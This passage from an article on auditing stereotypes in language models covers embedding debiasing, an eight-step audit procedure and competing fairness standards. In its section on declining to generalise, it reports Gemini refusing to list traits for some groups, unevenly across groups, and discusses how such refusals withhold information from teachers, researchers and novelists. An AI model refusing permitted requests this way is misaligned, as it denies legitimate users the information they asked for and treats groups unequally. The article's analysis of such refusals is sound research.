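A simplified case with one pair of words shows why. Suppose the vectors for "friendly" and "unfriendly" have the same length, and the dot product measures how strongly each word is related to a job title. Removing the difference between the two vectors moves both to their midpoint, so each dot product becomes the average of the original two.

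| | Friendly / unfriendly, before | Friendly / unfriendly, after | Total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Engineer | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.4 |

After debiasing, the embedding of "nurse" is no longer closer to "friendly" than to "unfriendly". But "nurse" is still twice as strongly related to both words as "engineer" is, so a description of nurses might still focus on warmth. This debiasing is the simplest form of the method that Omrani and colleagues used, and they did not measure representativeness.

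The method of Ungless and colleagues could have a wider effect, because their loss falls when a name moves away from both "friendly" and "unfriendly". In principle, this weakens the link between the name and the topic of warmth. But their test compared favourable words with unfavourable ones, so its results do not show whether the link weakened.

Nicolas and Caliskan conclude that debiasing may indirectly reduce differences in representativeness, but that developers should test whether it does. The test should also use text that the model writes. Ungless and colleagues warn that bias in embeddings often doesn't predict bias in applications, citing a 2021 paper co-authored by Adam Lopez.

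### An audit procedure

An audit needs to combine several kinds of evidence to detect skew, because each study so far leaves something out. The steps below would cover the main gaps.

1. Refer to each group in several ways. Labels such as "Hispanic people" can bring in definitions, and names have associations of their own, so Nicolas and Caliskan recommend testing both, along with other signals such as pronouns. Names also need checking. Ungless and colleagues found that "Leroy", which appears in standard tests as a Black name, is not predominantly a Black name. No first name shows that someone is bisexual, so for sexuality an auditor could mention a partner instead.

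2. Use several tasks, including free lists of traits, selections and ratings. Stories or reference letters show whether a pattern in lists carries over to ordinary use, which it apparently did not for Gemini.

3. Allow negative answers. A list of traits should include words such as "incompetent" as well as compliments, and people and models should get the same list.

4. Vary the wording and repeat each version. With seven groups, three tasks, five wordings and 75 runs of each, an audit would collect 7,875 answers. Seventy-five runs is just above the 73 unanimous picks needed to show that a model's underlying rate is at least 95%.

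5. Count refusals for each group. Suppose a model refuses six of ten prompts and picks a warmth trait in the other four. Warmth then makes up 100% of the answers but only 40% of the runs, and nobody knows what the other six would have been. An auditor should report both figures.

6. Calculate direction and representativeness separately. The report should also give the share of words that concern neither dimension, and show whether the result changes when ambiguous words such as "brave" move from one category to another.

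7. Ask a sample of people the same questions. The sample should include members of the groups, and the auditor should compare one person's list with one of the model's lists as well as comparing the totals.

8. Decide in advance how large a difference counts as a failure. An auditor who tested 87 groups at the usual 5% threshold would expect about four false alarms even from a model with no skew.

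Most of the audit costs little because a program can collect thousands of answers quickly. The human sample and the checks on how a program has sorted the words cost more. A developer with a limited budget could start with free lists for a few groups and run the full audit only if one of them looked lopsided.

### Should models match people, treat groups alike or decline?

An audit can measure how differently a model describes women and men, but someone has to decide what result would count as fair. Auditors could use at least three standards, and the same model might pass one and fail another.

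The first standard is that a model should describe groups as people do. This gives auditors a benchmark. It also suits researchers who use models to study public opinion, since a model that omitted a common stereotype would mislead them. Users may also prefer familiar descriptions. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) reports that users often found stereotypical images closer to what they had expected.

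One objection is that people's descriptions are themselves biased. A model that matched them perfectly would still describe women as warm and men as competent, and the experiments by Allan and colleagues suggest that readers would adopt some of that bias. Auditors would also have to choose whose descriptions to match, because a group's own members may describe it differently than outsiders do.

A second standard is that warmth should have about the same share in descriptions of every group, and so should competence. Auditors could apply this standard without a human survey, and it resembles the comparison of selection rates in hiring law. They could use it to detect the contrast between groups X and Y immediately. However, a model that described every group only as kind would pass, so auditors would also need to check that descriptions of each group include both dimensions.

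Equal treatment also makes little sense for groups defined by a role. Descriptions of nurses and engineers can reasonably differ, and making them identical would remove information. There was a similar tradeoff in the 2025 study of AI-generated images, where rewriting prompts reduced stereotypes but could make the images fit their context less well.

Public preferences give this standard some support. When Sim and colleagues asked how image generators should show women and men in different occupations, most people preferred either the real proportions or a more equal balance. Fewer than 5% wanted pictures that reversed the stereotypes, although only those pictures had reduced bias. Character traits have no real proportions to copy, so balance is the nearest equivalent.

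Finally, a model could decline to generalise about groups. Bisexual people differ from one another too much for five adjectives to describe them, so a refusal may be the most accurate answer. Refusing also avoids spreading a stereotype as if it were neutral information.

Refusing has drawbacks, however. Teachers, researchers and novelists have good reasons to ask how society sees a group, and a model can answer them without endorsing the stereotype. Refusals can also leave users with less information about some groups than others. Gemini refused most often for heterosexual people and least often for men. And a model that refuses to list a group's traits may still show the skew when it has to describe someone in a reference letter or a story. If developers trained a model only to refuse direct questions, an audit based on those questions would miss any skew that remained in its other writing.

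The best standard depends on what the user asked for. When someone asks how society sees a group, the model should report people's views accurately and label them as stereotypes. When a model describes or ranks individuals, as in hiring, equal treatment is the better standard, because a person's group is a poor guide to their kindness or skill. When someone asks what a group is really like, the model should explain that its members vary, and do so equally readily for every group.

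Ostrow and Lopez asked for society's view, so the first standard applies to their results. By that standard, Gemini failed less in describing women and men than in describing heterosexual people, whom the human participants associated almost equally with warmth and competence.
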